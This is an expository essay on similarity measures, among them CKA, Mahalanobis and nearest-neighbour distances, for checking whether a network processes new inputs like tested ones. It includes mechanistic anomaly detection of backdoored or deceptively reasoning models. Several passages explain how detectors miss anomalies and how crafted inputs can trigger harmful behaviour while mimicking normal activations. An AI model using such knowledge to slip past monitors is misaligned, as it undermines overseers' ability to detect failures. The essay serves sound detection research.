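# Similarity measures for judging whether a neural network processes a new input the way it processed tested ones

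## What it would take to show that a new input is processed like tested ones

A neural network's behavior depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that training sets automatically. Because nobody writes down the rules the network follows, developers learn how it behaves mostly by checking its outputs on a finite set of inputs. Users then give it other inputs. Similarity measures are a proposed way to extend the test results to those inputs. They compare what happens inside the network on a new input with what happened on the tested ones. The reasoning is that if the same internal computation runs in both cases, the test results should hold for the new input too. Researchers have built such measures from distances between internal states, internal features that two inputs share, maps of the network's circuitry, and how small changes in the weights affect the network's response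 to each input.

More testing only partly removes the limits of testing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many clean results a safety claim needs. A model that gives a harmful answer to 1% of prompts has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 independent prompts without one, so 299 clean prompts are fair evidence of a rate below 1%. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Kaur adds two requirements that more prompts alone do not meet. The test inputs have to represent the inputs the model will receive in use, and a good result has to reflect some general property of the model, not just success on those particular prompts. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) makes much the same point about safety cases, the written arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Confidence in a safety case that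 generalizes from test results depends on how representative the test conditions were and how much they covered.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a network that takes n-bit strings and outputs 1 on each of the hundred strings that have been checked. Sampling puts its average output at 1. An estimate that starts from an expected average of 0, and infers nothing about unchecked strings from the checked ones, is 100/2ⁿ, which is close to 0 when n is large. The two estimates differ because sampling assumes that the hundred strings are like the rest. A similarity measure is meant to check that assumption for one input at a time, using the network's internals.

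### The common procedure

Most networks are stacks of layers. Each layer combines a list of numbers using its weights, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the new list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for one input is its activation. An image classifier might reduce a photograph to 512 numbers at its second-to-last layer, and the last layer turns those into one score per label. Language models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a list for each token. Each layer computes something from that list and adds the result to it, and the running total is called the residual stream. To examine a language model's state halfway through its computation, researchers usually record the residual stream at a middle layer.

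The similarity measures all follow the same steps:

1. Run the network on the tested set, the inputs on which someone has observed its behavior and judged it acceptable, and record something internal, such as the activations at one layer.
2. Run the network on the new input and record the same thing.
3. Compute a similarity score, a number for how close the new record is to the old ones.
4. Compare the score with an acceptance threshold fixed in advance.
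5. If the input passes, infer that the tested behavior transfers: on inputs like this one the network behaves as it did on the tested set, and fails no more often.

The first four steps are computation and always yield an answer. The inference in step 5 rests on two claims that need separate evidence. The *mechanism claim* is that a good score indicates that the network used the same internal computation, or mechanism, to get from input to output as it did on tested inputs. Checking this requires a network with at least two known ways of reaching the same output, so that an experimenter can see whether the score distinguishes them. The *transfer claim* is that the network fails on inputs with good scores at the same rate as on the tested set. Checking this requires new inputs with known correct answers, so that the experimenter can count the failures among those that pass the threshold.

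A network can process a new input the way it processed tested ones and still get it wrong. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the case of a classifier that has learned only to separate cats from dogs. Shown an airplane, it may confidently answer "dog" because the airplane has some feature that separates dogs from cats. The answer is wrong even though the computation could be the usual one. A score can also predict correct answers without carrying any information about mechanism. It might simply pick out easy inputs, on which the network seldom fails whatever computation it uses.

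### One output, two routes

A program small enough to work through by hand illustrates what "the same mechanism" means. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, considers a program that takes three positive integers a, b and c, computes max(a, b) and max(b, c), and accepts if the two are equal. On (3, 9, 5), the program accepts because b is the largest of the three, which makes both maxima 9. b is the largest in roughly a third of all triples. On (7, 2, 7), the program accepts because a and c are equal, which makes both maxima 7. These are the only two ways the maxima can match, since if b is smaller than a or c, they match only when a = c.

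The a = c route is rare enough for a test to miss. If each number is drawn at random from 1 to 1,000, the route accounts for about one acceptance in 670, and a tester who examined 500 accepted triples would have a 47% chance of never seeing it. Suppose the program's owner relies on the program to confirm that b is at least as large as its neighbors. Then every acceptance by the a = c route with b smaller than its neighbors is an error, yet the tester may well report no errors.

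A useful score for this program would record which number each max operation returned. On the tested triples, both operations return b. On (7, 2, 7), one returns a and the other returns c. The raw inputs are a worse guide, since 7, 2 and 7 are all ordinary numbers, while (40,000, 90,000, 12) is far outside the tested range and both operations still return b.

Neyman uses a hypothetical estimator, an algorithm that predicts a program's output using only the explanatory arguments it is given. If it is given a proof that the program accepts whenever b is largest, it should return 1 for (3, 9, 5). For (7, 2, 7) it should return something close to 0, because the proof does not cover that case, although the program does accept it. When the program accepts an input and the estimator does not predict this from the arguments, the program has accepted that input by a different route. For a neural network,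 nobody has the proof, so Neyman suggests learning the explanatory arguments during training by gradient descent, the same step-by-step adjustment that trains the network.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Neyman did this work with the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which had posed the general problem in November 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. There, Paul Christiano described joint work with Mark Xu. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of extracting a model's internal knowledge about the world.

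Christiano and Xu use the example of a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour. On a trusted set of cases, the cameras show a diamond because the diamond is there. On a new case, the model again predicts a diamond on camera, but a thief may have left a fake in its place or tampered with the cameras, and the predicted pictures would look the same. Christiano and Xu proposed finding an explanation of why the model predicts a diamond on the trusted cases (the "normal reason") and then checking whether that explanation covers the new case. More generally, let f be a function that runs the model and computes some property of its output, D a training set on which f varies around its mean E[f], and x\* a new input. The task is to determine how much of the deviation f(x\*) − E[f] comes from the reasons that account for the variation on D.

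Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, describe a problem close to the procedure above. A defender has the trained weights and a trusted set on which the model is known to behave normally, and must decide whether a new output arose from mechanisms consistent with that set. They observe that one can often check whether an output is correct, but not whether normal mechanisms produced it. Since researchers cannot reliably obtain models that reason deceptively on their own, they mostly test their methods on backdoors. They train a network to switch its behavior whenever a trigger appears, such as a checkerboard pattern in an image, which gives the network a second mechanism that the experimenter knows about. ARC also suggested less artificial pairs of mechanisms. For example, a character in a story may answer a factual question wrongly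 because the model lacks the fact, or because the character would not know it.

ARC itself raised a difficulty with the proposal. If nobody tried to rob the vault in the trusted cases, a clever defense that stops a robber is also a new reason for the diamond to appear on camera, so a detector may flag it along with the tampering. A reader called Vaniver, commenting on the Alignment Forum copy, thought that wanting things done for unusual reasons was the typical important case. A low similarity score is therefore weak evidence of failure, since the network may just have handled a new kind of input well.

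A more basic problem is that "mechanism" has no settled definition. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that current methods for breaking activations into features identify which features are active, whereas the mechanisms lie in the network's weights. ARC's June 2026 update, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, says that nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it", and that the work is now mostly a low priority. ARC's executive director still plans, according to *returning to arc*, to find mechanistic explanations and use them to detect misalignment. Without an agreed definition, researchers have to choose a proxy for "same mechanism" with each similarity measure. They can test whether two inputs were processed by the same mechanism only where they have planted the different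 mechanisms or already understand them.

### Spotting odd inputs is a different task

Far more papers study whether an input is out-of-distribution, meaning that it comes from a different source or population than the reference data. This change in the data is called a distribution shift. Li and colleagues describe two common kinds. A covariate shift changes the inputs without changing their correct labels, as when a classifier trained on photographs of animals is given cartoons of the same animals. A semantic shift introduces classes that were not in the training data, such as the airplane shown to the cat-and-dog classifier.

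Researchers usually evaluate a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen anomalous input as more anomalous than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUROC summarizes performance over all possible thresholds, it does not measure how many anomalous inputs the detector misses at the threshold a user has chosen.

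Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect photographs of dogs using a standard distance between activations. The distance did barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.537. The network had not been trained to distinguish dogs from cats, and its activations for the two overlapped heavily. The distance may still have measured the network's processing accurately, since the network perhaps does handle a dog much as it handles a cat, even though every label it gives a dog is wrong.

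A high AUROC would not have been enough either, because a detector can separate cartoons from photographs perfectly by their style even when the network labels both by the same route and equally well. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) found that detectors based on internal features were better at spotting out-of-distribution inputs than detectors based on the network's confidence, but worse at catching the network's failures. A hospital that chose its detector by AUROC on out-of-distribution images could therefore choose the one that misses more of the network's mistakes.

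### What false acceptance costs

Suppose 10,000 new inputs arrive. The network processes 9,900 of them as it did the tested set and fails on 0.1% of those, or about 10. It processes the other 100 differently and fails on 20% of them, or 20. Without a filter, the overall failure rate is about 0.30%, three times the tested rate.

If the user adds a score that flags 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, or 495 inputs, they accept 9,405 + 10 = 9,415 inputs. Of these, 9.4 + 2 = 11.4 are expected to fail, a rate of about 0.12%. The ten inputs that the score should have flagged but did not are false acceptances: the user treats them as processed like the tested ones when they are not. They make up about a thousandth of the accepted inputs and account for about a sixth of the expected failures.

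If s is the share of false acceptances among accepted inputs, the failure rate among accepted inputs is

0.1% + s × (20% − 0.1%).

The tested rate therefore carries over exactly only if s is zero or the other way of processing is no more prone to failure. The size of s depends on how often the score misses a differently processed input and on how many such inputs there are. The table varies both and keeps the example's other numbers fixed.

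| Share of new inputs processed differently | Failure rate with no filter | Score misses 50% of them | Score misses 10% | Score misses 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.30% | 0.21% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| 10% | 2.09% | 1.20% | 0.33% | 0.12% |
| 50% | 10.05% | 6.96% | 2.00% | 0.31% |

A score that misses one in ten anomalous inputs works well in the top row, but in the bottom row it gives the user twenty times the tested failure rate. Its AUROC is the same in both rows because AUROC does not depend on how common anomalous inputs are. The tested set cannot be used to estimate how common they are, because it does not contain them.

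Wrong flags mainly cause the user to set aside inputs unnecessarily. In the worked example, the user sets aside 585 inputs, 495 of which were processed normally. Even with no wrong flags, the failure rate among accepted inputs would still be about 0.12%.

The example also assumes that the ten inputs the score misses fail at the same 20% rate as the ninety it catches. But the score may miss exactly those inputs on which the network fails. All ten could then be failures, and the failure rate among accepted inputs would be 0.21% with the detection figures unchanged. An attacker would aim for this, and Keenan and colleagues cite work showing that adversaries can craft inputs that trigger harmful behavior while the activations mimic normal ones.

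## Similarity indices for whole datasets, and why they cannot vouch for one input

Researchers built the best-known similarity measures to test whether two networks, or two layers of one network, have learned to represent the same data in the same way, not to judge a single new input. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys these measures and gives their common form. Both networks process the same N inputs, and each network's activations at one layer form a table with one row per input and one column per neuron. The index turns the two tables into a single number. The columns need not correspond, but a given row must belong to the same input in both tables.

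Someone who wants to extend a test result has the opposite problem, with one network and different inputs. The indices are still worth understanding because people often use them to claim that two computations are alike, and because the same failures occur in measures that do score single inputs.

### What the indices compute

The order of the neurons is arbitrary, so neuron 5 in one network has no particular counterpart in the other, and subtracting one table from the other would be no use. The indices handle this in different ways.

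*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) comes from neuroscience. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) describes it as computing the distance between every pair of inputs in each network, then taking the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. If both networks place a cat photograph nearer to a dog than to a truck, the score goes up. Only the order of the distances counts, not their size, as *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) points out.

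*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the first network's neurons and a weighted sum of the second's that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is the average of these correlations. One variant, SVCCA, first drops the directions in which the activations vary least. Another, PWCCA, gives more weight to directions that account for more of the layer's activity.

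*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) is now among the most widely used. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for this purpose because of a flaw in CCA. The CCA score stays the same if one multiplies either table by any invertible matrix, and they proved that an index with this property gives the same result for essentially every representation once the layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. Let X and Y be the two tables after centering, which means subtracting each neuron's average over the inputs. Linear CKA, the usual version, is

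CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The same number comes from comparing inputs instead of neurons. XXᵀ lists the dot product of every pair of inputs in the first network and YYᵀ does so for the second, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two lists. It runs from 0 to 1. It does not change if one rotates or reflects the activations, reorders the neurons, or multiplies a whole table by a positive constant. It does change if one stretches some directions more than others.

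Kornblith and colleagues tested the indices on a matching task. They trained ten copies of a small image classifier from different random starting weights, then used each index to find, for each layer of one copy, the most similar layer of another. A match was correct if the two layers were at the same depth. Accuracy was 99.3% for linear CKA and between 1.4% and 15.1% for the CCA variants.

### Why a single new input does not fit

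If the new input is the only row in each table, each neuron's average over the inputs is its value on that input, so centering leaves only zeros and CKA is 0/0. Adding one tested input does not help, because centering two rows always makes them equal and opposite. CKA is then exactly 1 however the network processed the two inputs, as long as it gave them different activations.

If we instead put tested inputs in X and new inputs in Y, we have to pair each new input with a tested one, and the score depends on how we pair them. Treating each token as a row gives plenty of rows for a single prompt, but the tokens still have to be paired, and token 12 of one prompt seldom has a natural counterpart in another.

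Pairing does work when the two conditions share their inputs. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) applies CKA within one language model, comparing its activations with and without a system prompt (instructions placed before the user's text). This use is sensible, and it is closer to the question here than comparing two networks. CKA measures how much the instructions changed the processing across a batch, but it cannot show which request in the batch the model handled differently.

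### One input among ten thousand

The effect of averaging is easiest to see with one neuron. Suppose it outputs +1 on 5,000 inputs and −1 on another 5,000, and the next layer uses only the sign. With one neuron per table, CKA is the squared correlation between two columns of numbers, so comparing the neuron's column with itself gives 1.

If one value now flips from +1 to −1, the network gives the opposite answer on that input. The columns' products sum to 9,998 instead of 10,000, and CKA is about (9,998/10,000)², or 0.9996. If that input is the one being checked, any practical CKA threshold would result in a false acceptance.

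If we instead restore the flipped value and change one of the +1 values to 10,000, its sign is still positive, so the network's answers stay the same on all 10,000 inputs. The products now sum to 19,999, but the spread of the second column has grown so much that CKA falls to about 0.0004.

Neither result is specific to one neuron. *The System Prompt Illusion* shows that a small change makes CKA fall below 1 by at most about 2‖E‖²/‖XᵀX‖, where E is the difference between the two tables. This limit is proportional to the square of the change's size. For the flipped value, the limit is 0.0008 and the actual fall is 0.0004.

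For large changes there is a theorem by Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*. They copy a set of activations, move some of the inputs a distance c in one direction, and compute what linear CKA between the original and the copy tends to as c grows. The limit is

ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖²/s × √d.

Here ρ is the share of inputs in the smaller group (moved or unmoved), m is that group's average activation, s is the average squared length of all the activations, and d is an estimate of how many dimensions the activations effectively occupy. In the one-neuron example the last two factors are 1, so moving a single value further out lowers CKA toward 1/9,999, or about 0.0001. The move need not affect the rest of the network, because the next layer computes exactly what it did before if its weights are orthogonal to the direction of the move.

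Davari and colleagues also tried this on real activations. In a classifier's last hidden layer, they moved the activations of a group of images in a direction that crossed no class boundaries. CKA dropped quickly toward 0, although a single linear classifier could sort both the original and moved versions with over 90% accuracy. In another experiment, they retrained a network to keep its outputs close to the original's while making the grid of CKA values between its layers match a chosen pattern, in one case a Christmas tree. The network's accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 85.4%, both when they raised the similarity between the first and last layers and when they lowered the similarity between all layers.

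The retraining result is weaker evidence about mechanisms than it looks. Retraining changed the weights, so the network may have computed its answers differently afterwards, even with equal accuracy. But when Davari and colleagues plotted the last hidden layer of one retrained network, a cluster of images from a single class had moved far away from everything else. This is the change the theorem describes, and the optimization produced it although nothing had specified it. Davari and colleagues say that they do not mean to discredit CKA, and that some of the troublesome changes may not arise in many applications.

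High scores can also mislead. In the same paper, the early layers of a normally trained network had very high CKA similarity to those of a network trained on random labels and to those of an untrained network, even though the three networks had drastically different filters.

### Whether the indices track what networks do

Most of the debate about these measures has been over which changes should not affect a score. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) explains that this is because there is no outside standard for a good score.

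Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, checked the indices against behavior. They deleted parts of the activations of BERT, an early language model, starting with the directions of least variance. They counted a deletion as detectable by an index if the measured difference exceeded the usual one between two copies of BERT trained from different starting weights. CKA detected the deletion only after 97% of the directions were gone. By then the accuracy of a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, had fallen from 80% to 63% on a task where guessing gives 50%. PWCCA detected it after about 55%, but was too sensitive to the starting weights. It rated the same layer in two copies as less similar than distant layers in one copy.

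They then took large collections of networks, measured how far each one's activations were from those of the most accurate network, and correlated that distance with the gap in accuracy. The table gives some of the rank correlations, where 1 would mean that a larger distance always went with a larger gap. It includes the orthogonal Procrustes distance, which measures the difference left after rotating one network's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible.

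| What differs between the networks | Accuracy compared | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and depth of layer | Probe for sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Starting weights and deleted directions | Probe for sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Random seed in fine-tuning | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Seeds in pretraining and fine-tuning | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
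| Seeds in pretraining and fine-tuning | Sentence pairs with numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| Random seed in training | Corrupted photographs | 0.060 | 0.041 | not computed |

The last four rows matter most here, because the accuracy is measured on out-of-distribution inputs while the activations come from ordinary ones. They test a version of the transfer claim that concerns networks instead of inputs. The results support it moderately for one kind of sentence pair and hardly at all for the others. Ding and colleagues suggest that the harder cases may have had less variation in accuracy to detect. The networks are small and now old, but I know of no mathematical reason why larger ones would behave better.

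*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) made such tests systematic, applying six tests to 24 measures across 14 network architectures and seven datasets. Two of the tests follow Ding and colleagues in comparing similarity scores with differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. The other four use networks set up so that they should differ. In the test closest to the mechanism claim, the training data contains a shortcut, an artificial feature that gives away the label. Some networks train with a shortcut that is always right, some with a random one, and some with a mixture. A good measure should rate networks from the same group as more alike than networks from different groups. But passing this test would show only that a measure can sort networks, not whether a network used the shortcut on a particular input, since one network can use it on some inputs and not on others.

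In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) ran a similar check with known architectures. They treated one network as an unknown brain and tested whether CKA could identify its architecture among six candidates. The correct architecture scored highest for every target they tried, but some wrong ones scored nearly as high. A correct ranking therefore does not guarantee the clear gap between right and wrong candidates that an acceptance threshold needs.

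Later work has not settled how much a similarity score reveals about function. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) finds consistent trends between the CKA of two language models and how they behave when they interact. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compares CKA with stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and tests whether the hybrid still works. The two measures can diverge considerably on artificial inputs that the first network represents the same way it represents the originals. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves that, because RSA, SVCCA and CKA depend only on activations, even a perfect score does not determine how the networks would respond to changes in their weights.

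The most optimistic result is theoretical. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) consider two networks that solve the same task, where a linear map (plus a constant) turns one network's activations into the other's at two adjacent layers. They prove that the individual neurons then match too, up to reordering and rescaling, provided that the task uses every neuron in the earlier layer. If it uses only some, at least that many match. They also prove that a match at the final layer implies a match at the earlier ones. So for hard tasks and networks without spare neurons, the choice of index should matter less than the arguments above suggest. But the theorems assume a match over a given set of task inputs. They do not show that the match holds for an input outside that set, or that a network processes any two inputs inside it in the same way.

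### Small samples and noise

Ordinary CKA can also mislead a tester who has few inputs, because it gives high scores to unrelated random numbers when there are many more neurons than inputs. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) demonstrates this bias and quotes an approximation for the score. For two random tables with N inputs and P neurons each, it simplifies to P/(P + N + 1), which is about 0.98 with 100 inputs and 4,096 neurons.

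The inflation comes from the dot product of each input with itself. A corrected version of CKA removes this inflation, so its score stays near zero on random data. Murphy and colleagues also compared image classifiers with human brain recordings, then shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures. Shuffling barely changed the ordinary score, while the corrected score went to zero. Anyone who reports a CKA value from a small test set should therefore use the correction and a shuffled control.

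The correction does not help with irrelevant activity. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows mathematically that adding strong random noise to a copy of a representation lowers the CKA between the copy and the original to the order of √(k/P), where k is the number of dimensions the original occupies and P is now the number of samples. With 10 dimensions and 10,000 samples, that is about 0.03, although the copy still contains everything the original did.

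CKA can be made more local with a kernel that emphasizes close neighbors over distant inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) finds that linear CKA is stable with 10,000 images, whereas a strongly local version still varies slightly more with 30,000, because it depends more on which images are in the sample.

### Scores for single inputs

*Pointwise Representational Similarity* (Kolling, Speicher and colleagues, 2023) gives each input its own score. Row i of XXᵀ contains the dot products of input i's representation with those of all the inputs in the first network, and row i of YYᵀ contains the same for the second network. The pointwise score for input i is the cosine of the angle between these two rows. It is high when the input relates to the other inputs in the same way in both networks, and its average over the dataset behaves much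 like CKA.

In the one-neuron example, this fixes one failure but not the other. When one value flips sign, that input scores −0.9998 and the other 9,999 score +0.9998, so the changed input stands out. When one value moves to 10,000, every input scores about 0.02, including the 9,999 whose values did not change, because the outlier shifts the average and dominates every row.

Kolling and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights. Earlier work had reported CKA above 0.9 for such pairs. Most of the 10,000 test images scored high, but on average 710 scored below 0.85. The two networks disagreed most often about the low-scoring images, and most of those images were misclassified. Part of the misclassification follows from the disagreement, since two networks that give different labels cannot both be right. When the researchers distorted a tenth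 of the test images, the distorted images scored lower than the rest.

The pointwise score may therefore warn of errors, but computing it requires training a second network. It is less useful for deciding whether the tested behavior transfers. If both networks learned the same shortcut, they can agree on an input and both be wrong. More fundamentally, the score compares one input in two networks, so a high value means only that both place it in the same position relative to the tested inputs, however far from them that is. For example, two cat-and-dog classifiers might both put an airplane far from every cat and dog, in the same direction, and the airplane would score close to 1.

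Comparing sets of nearest neighbors has the same limitation. For each input, one lists its k nearest neighbors in each network and divides the number that appear on both lists by the number that appear on either. With ten neighbors and six in common, the score is 6/14, or 0.43. A single outlier has little effect on the scores, because moving one input far away changes only the lists that contained it. *RL's Razor* (2025) uses a related index that restricts CKA to pairs of inputs that are close neighbors in both networks, but it also yields one number for the whole dataset. The airplane's ten nearest tested images may well be the same ten in both classifiers, however far away they are. Their distance has to be measured separately, from the new input to its nearest tested neighbors within a single network.

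## Distance from tested inputs in activation space

Measuring how far a new input's activation lies from those of the tested inputs requires only one network. The usual measures are the Mahalanobis distance and the distance to the nearest tested activations. A related measure, the energy score, uses only the network's outputs. Researchers developed all three to detect out-of-distribution inputs to image classifiers, with the training data as the reference set. To extend a test result to a new input, one would use the tested inputs as the reference set instead.

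Besides AUROC, papers in this field report a miss rate, usually labeled FPR95. It is the share of out-of-distribution inputs that pass as normal when the threshold is set so that 95% of normal inputs pass.

### Mahalanobis distance

Activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, so a shift of 5 units may be ordinary in one direction and unprecedented in another. The Mahalanobis distance measures each shift relative to the usual spread. Let f(x) be the activation for input x, μ the average activation over the reference set, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of neurons varies together. Then

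d(x) = √[(f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)].

If the neurons vary independently, calculating the distance means dividing each neuron's difference from its average by its standard deviation, squaring the results, adding them up and taking the square root.

In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee and colleagues (2018) adapted the distance to neural classifiers. They compute a separate mean for each class but one covariance for all classes, and score an input by its distance to the nearest class mean. They justified this by noting that if each class's activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the same covariance, the class probabilities take exactly the form that a classifier's last layer produces. They inferred that a trained classifier's activations might well be Gaussian. The inference is weak, because other distributions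 lead to probabilities of the same form.

They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested whether the distance could pick out photographs of house numbers. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, the distance at the second-to-last layer rejected 54.5% of the house numbers, compared with 32.5% for the classifier's confidence. A weighted sum of the distances at all layers rejected 91.5%, and earlier layers often did better than the last one. Fitting the weights requires examples of abnormal inputs as well as normal ones. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared about 40 detectors under uniform conditions in *OpenOOD v1.5*, and the multi-layer version did worse than the single-layer version on all four standard benchmarks.

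Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, checked the Gaussian assumption on classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. If the activations for a class were Gaussian and had many dimensions, they would all have nearly the same length. In one strong network, SwinV2-B, the lengths varied far more. The Mahalanobis distance tended to grow with the length, so inputs with short activations, such as plain black images, usually passed regardless of their content.

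As a remedy, Müller and Hein propose dividing each activation by its length before computing the means and the covariance. For SwinV2-B, this cut the miss rate on NINCO, a set of photographs outside ImageNet's classes, from 58.2% to 31.3%. They also tested 17 kinds of artificial noise. The original distance had a miss rate of 10% or more on ten of them, while the normalized version stayed below 10% on all 17.

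The method inverts the covariance matrix of the activations, which is possible only if the reference set contains more inputs than there are neurons. A language model with activations of 4,096 numbers would need more than 4,096 tested prompts, or a workaround such as adding a small constant to the matrix's diagonal.

### Distance to the nearest reference activations

Measuring the distance to individual reference inputs avoids the Gaussian assumption. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, first divide every activation by its length, so that z(x) = f(x)/‖f(x)‖. They then sort the reference inputs by how far their normalized activations are from that of the new input. The score is the distance to the k-th in the list:

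r(x) = ‖z(x) − z₍ₖ₎‖.

A larger k makes the score less sensitive to a few odd reference inputs. Sun and colleagues chose k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet, whose training set has 1.2 million images. When they used a random 1% of those images and k = 10, the miss rate was 54.3%, compared with 54.7% for the full set, which suggests that a small tested set may be enough.

Normalizing the activations to unit length mattered far more than the choice of k, and it lowered the miss rate by 61 percentage points in one ImageNet network. In-distribution inputs had longer activation vectors than out-of-distribution ones, so without normalization they were also further from each other. The squared distance between two normalized activations is 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so the score depends only on their directions.

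Sun and colleagues also prove that a threshold on this distance matches the best possible decision rule, given the density estimated from the reference inputs. The proof assumes that out-of-distribution inputs are equally likely to fall anywhere outside the region where normal inputs are dense. Inputs that cause trouble in practice are seldom spread so evenly. For example, when a classifier trained to recognize cats but not dogs was shown dogs, their activations fell largely among those of the cats.

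The score requires storing every reference activation. At 2,048 numbers per image, all of ImageNet takes about 2.5 billion numbers, compared with about 4 million for the covariance matrix used in the Mahalanobis distance. Searching the stored activations is still fast. Sun and colleagues measured 10.3 milliseconds per image, including the time to run the network, compared with 35.8 milliseconds for the Mahalanobis distance.

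### The energy score

A classifier's last layer gives each label a number called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use the logarithm of that total. If ℓᵢ(x) is the logit for label i and T is a constant, here 1, the energy is

E(x) = −T log Σᵢ exp(ℓᵢ(x)/T).

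Familiar inputs tend to have large logits and therefore low energy. In an example from the paper, a CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence, the probability it gave its top label, was 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for an image of a house number. The energies were further apart, at −11.19 and −7.11. Across six out-of-distribution datasets, replacing confidence with energy lowered the average miss rate from 51.0% to 33.0%, although the AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919. The score requires almost no computation beyond running the network.

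Adding the same amount to every logit changes the energy but not the probabilities, and the training objective depends only on the probabilities. Training therefore does not directly fix the level of the energy. This counts against Liu and colleagues' argument that training lowers the energy of training inputs, so that energy reflects how common an input is.

Energy depends only on the logits, so it cannot distinguish two routes to the same output. Suppose a network imitated the program that accepts (3, 9, 5) because b is largest and (7, 2, 7) because a and c are equal. If it gave both inputs the same logits, they would have the same energy. Energy can also be the same when the predicted labels differ, since logits of (10, 0) and (0, 10) both give an energy of about −10. Logits of (10, 0) and (5, −5) give identical probabilities but energies of about −10 and −5, so a threshold between those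 energies would flag only one of the two inputs.

### Which layer and which token

Detectors for image classifiers mostly use the second-to-last layer. For a language model, the designer must also choose which tokens' activations to compare. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a detector for a guardrail, a model that sorts prompts into safe and unsafe. The detector averages the second-to-last layer's activations over all tokens, then takes the Mahalanobis distance from this average to the nearer of the two class means.

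Averaging activations across tokens turns prompts of any length into vectors of the same size, but it dilutes local changes. If one token in a 1,000-token prompt shifts by 50 units, the average moves by 0.05. Using only the last token avoids this dilution, but at a middle layer that token's activation does not determine the next output, because later layers can still use the other tokens. Scoring every token separately makes false flags more likely in longer prompts. If each token has a 5% chance of a false flag, independently of the others, a normal 100-token prompt has a 99.4% chance of at least one.

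### Why a small distance can hide a change in behavior

Suppose a layer has two neurons. On the tested inputs, the first neuron outputs −10 or 10 equally often, and the second neuron's output is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Their variances are 100 and 0.01, and the Mahalanobis distance of a point (x₁, x₂) is √(x₁²/100 + x₂²/0.01). The point (10, 0) has distance 1 and the point (0, 1) has distance 10. A threshold of about 2.2 accepts 95% of the tested inputs.

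Suppose the network's behavior flips when the first neuron passes 15 and does not depend on the second neuron at all. No tested input passed 15, so the tests did not reveal this. The user accepts (20, 0) because its distance is only 2, although the behavior has changed there. The user also rejects (0, 1), where the behavior is unchanged.

| Point | Behavior | Mahalanobis distance | Distance to nearest tested activation | The same after normalization |
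|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | As tested | 1 | About 0 | About 0 |
| (0, 1) | As tested | 10 | About 10 | About 1.4 |
| (20, 0) | Flipped | 2 | About 10 | About 0 |

Any threshold on the raw nearest-neighbor distance that flags (20, 0) also flags (0, 1). Normalization, which helped a lot on photographs, makes the flip undetectable here because (10, 0) and (20, 0) point in the same direction. No threshold on any of the three distances separates the flipped point from the other two.

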